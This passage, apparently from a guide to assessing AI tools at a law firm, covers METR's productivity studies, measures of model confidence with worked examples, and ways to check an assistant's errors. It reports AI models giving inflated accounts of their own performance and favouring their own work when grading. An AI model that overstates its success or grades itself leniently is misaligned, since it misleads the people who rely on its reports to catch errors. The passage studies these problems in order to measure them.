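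METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. For programmers who had also taken part in the first study, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

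METR itself considers the data unreliable. Its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or kept certain tasks out of it. METR is therefore planning a different study. Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for 50 of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. But if she refuses to do the first 50 without AI and keeps them out of the trial, it will find no saving.

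Because of the follow-up, METR now thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, though it can't say by how much. The follow-up does not change the 2025 trial's finding about self-assessment, because a later speedup does not make the programmers' earlier estimates right.

#### Newer surveys

People now report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The most favourable end of the interval for METR's returning programmers is a 38% cut in time per task, or about 1.6 times as fast. The survey could still be right, because the two groups did different work and the trial probably understated the gain. But respondents had no better way than the programmers in the trial to know how long their work would have taken without AI.

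METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, the answers partly reflect what people believe about AI, not only what happened when they used it. Staff at a law firm might likewise rate a new assistant more highly if a partner had just announced how well it was working.

Reliability is probably harder to judge than speed. Programmers can time themselves, though they would still need another time to compare with. A lawyer may rate an assistant highly only because she hasn't discovered what it left out.

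### Confidence that models state about their own answers

A model can rate its confidence in each answer, and evaluators can compare these ratings with the results. Rabanser and colleagues use three measures for this.

Calibration error shows how far stated confidence differs from actual success. The evaluator sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, then finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these differences, with larger groups counting more:

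calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, that group adds nothing to the error.

Discrimination measures whether a model is more confident when it is right. It is the AUC again, applied to answers instead of patients. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie normally counts as half, but Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives ties no credit, so a model that always states the same confidence would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

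The Brier score combines the two. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the confidence and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better on all three measures.

#### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 answers right. Model A always states 80% confidence. Model B states 95% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong.

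| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Discrimination (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Model A reports 80% confidence in every answer and 80% of its answers are correct, so its calibration error is 0. Its discrimination is 0.5 because its correct and incorrect answers have the same confidence. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16.

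Model B's 80 right answers have 95% confidence, and its 20 wrong ones have 20%. Confidence therefore differs from accuracy by 0.05 for the right answers and 0.20 for the wrong ones, which makes the calibration error 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.08. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so discrimination is 1. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20², or 0.01.

Model B is less well calibrated but much more useful, because a lawyer can catch every error by checking only its 20 low-confidence answers. With Model A, she would have to check all 100. Model B's poor calibration is also easier to fix. Once the firm has seen enough results, it can read "95%" as almost certainly right and "20%" as almost certainly wrong. Reinterpreting the ratings can't help with Model A, because it gives its right and wrong answers the same rating.

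The Brier score can hide this difference when models vary in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.05, much better than Model A's 0.16, but its ratings are no more useful for finding its errors. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to measure predictability in their overall reliability figure, so part of any gain on that measure may come from better accuracy. A firm that wants to know which answers to check should ask for the discrimination figure separately.

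#### What agents' confidence has shown

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Recent models were better calibrated, especially Claude models, but discrimination generally improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones. Calibration and discrimination both declined modestly on harder GAIA tasks, though models varied widely.

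A model's calibration can improve even if its confidence ratings get no better at separating correct answers from errors. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 0.35 to 0.05, but its discrimination stays at 0.5. Rising accuracy may therefore explain some of the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found.

Asking a model for an overall judgement of its work may be even less useful. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study of older chatbots in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. People in the same study were also overconfident, but they lowered their estimates after doing the task. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tests newer models including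 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic.

#### Models that grade their own work

A model has no income to protect, but the second premise can still fail if its grades favour its own work. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models that handle both images and text graded their own conversations and one another's. A model might give its own work a high grade only because it did well or because it grades everyone generously, so the researchers adjusted for both.

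Suppose a model's work averages 50 points across all graders, the grades it gives average 60, and the average of all grades is 55. Its expected grade for its own work is 50 + 60 − 55, or 55. If it gives itself 65, it has favoured itself by ten points. The weakest model had the largest such bias in the study, at 12.9 points. Self-grading therefore made it look closer to the better models, an error that buyers especially need to avoid.

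Not every model shows this bias. *OPOR-Bench* (2025), a test of report writing, found that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own reports by only 0.03 points, while GPT-4o rated its own 0.02 points lower. The choice of grader mattered more, since DeepSeek-V3 gave the same reports an average of 4.02 and GPT-4o gave them 3.62.

### Where self-reports are useful

Satisfaction is good evidence that people find a tool useful. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for access to leading agents, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI. The programmers who refused to work without AI for METR's study gave similar evidence by their actions. But a tool can be worth having because it makes work less tiring or supplies a first draft, even if it is often wrong. OpenAI's researchers also complained in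 interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

User reports also help the firm find failures. A lawyer who reports that the assistant invented a notice period has probably looked at the contract, so a single complaint can be strong evidence of an error. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that there were no errors. The firm should make reporting easy and add each reported case to the tests it runs on new versions.

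The firm can also use a separate audit to estimate how many errors users miss. Suppose users report 20 errors in a batch of contracts, and an auditor who hasn't seen their reports finds 30 in the same batch, including 10 of the 20. The auditor found half of the errors that users reported. If the auditor also found half of all the errors in the batch, there are about 60 in total, and users noticed only a third of them. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, as omissions tend to be.

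The assistant's stated confidence can help a firm decide what to check, once the firm has tested it against outcomes. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer on 80 of 400 contracts, and 60 of those errors are among the 100 contracts where its stated confidence is below 70%. If lawyers review those 100 and correct every error, 20 errors remain in the other 300, a rate of about 7%. Reviewing 100 contracts at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave a rate of about 20% in the rest.

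To find that 7%, the firm has to check a random sample of the high-confidence answers as well as the low-confidence ones, because errors in unreviewed answers go straight to the client. If 100 independent high-confidence answers contain no errors, the error rate among such answers is probably below 3%. The confidence level should cover the whole task, as in "this list includes every change-of-control clause", because high confidence in each clause the assistant found can be justified even if it missed one.
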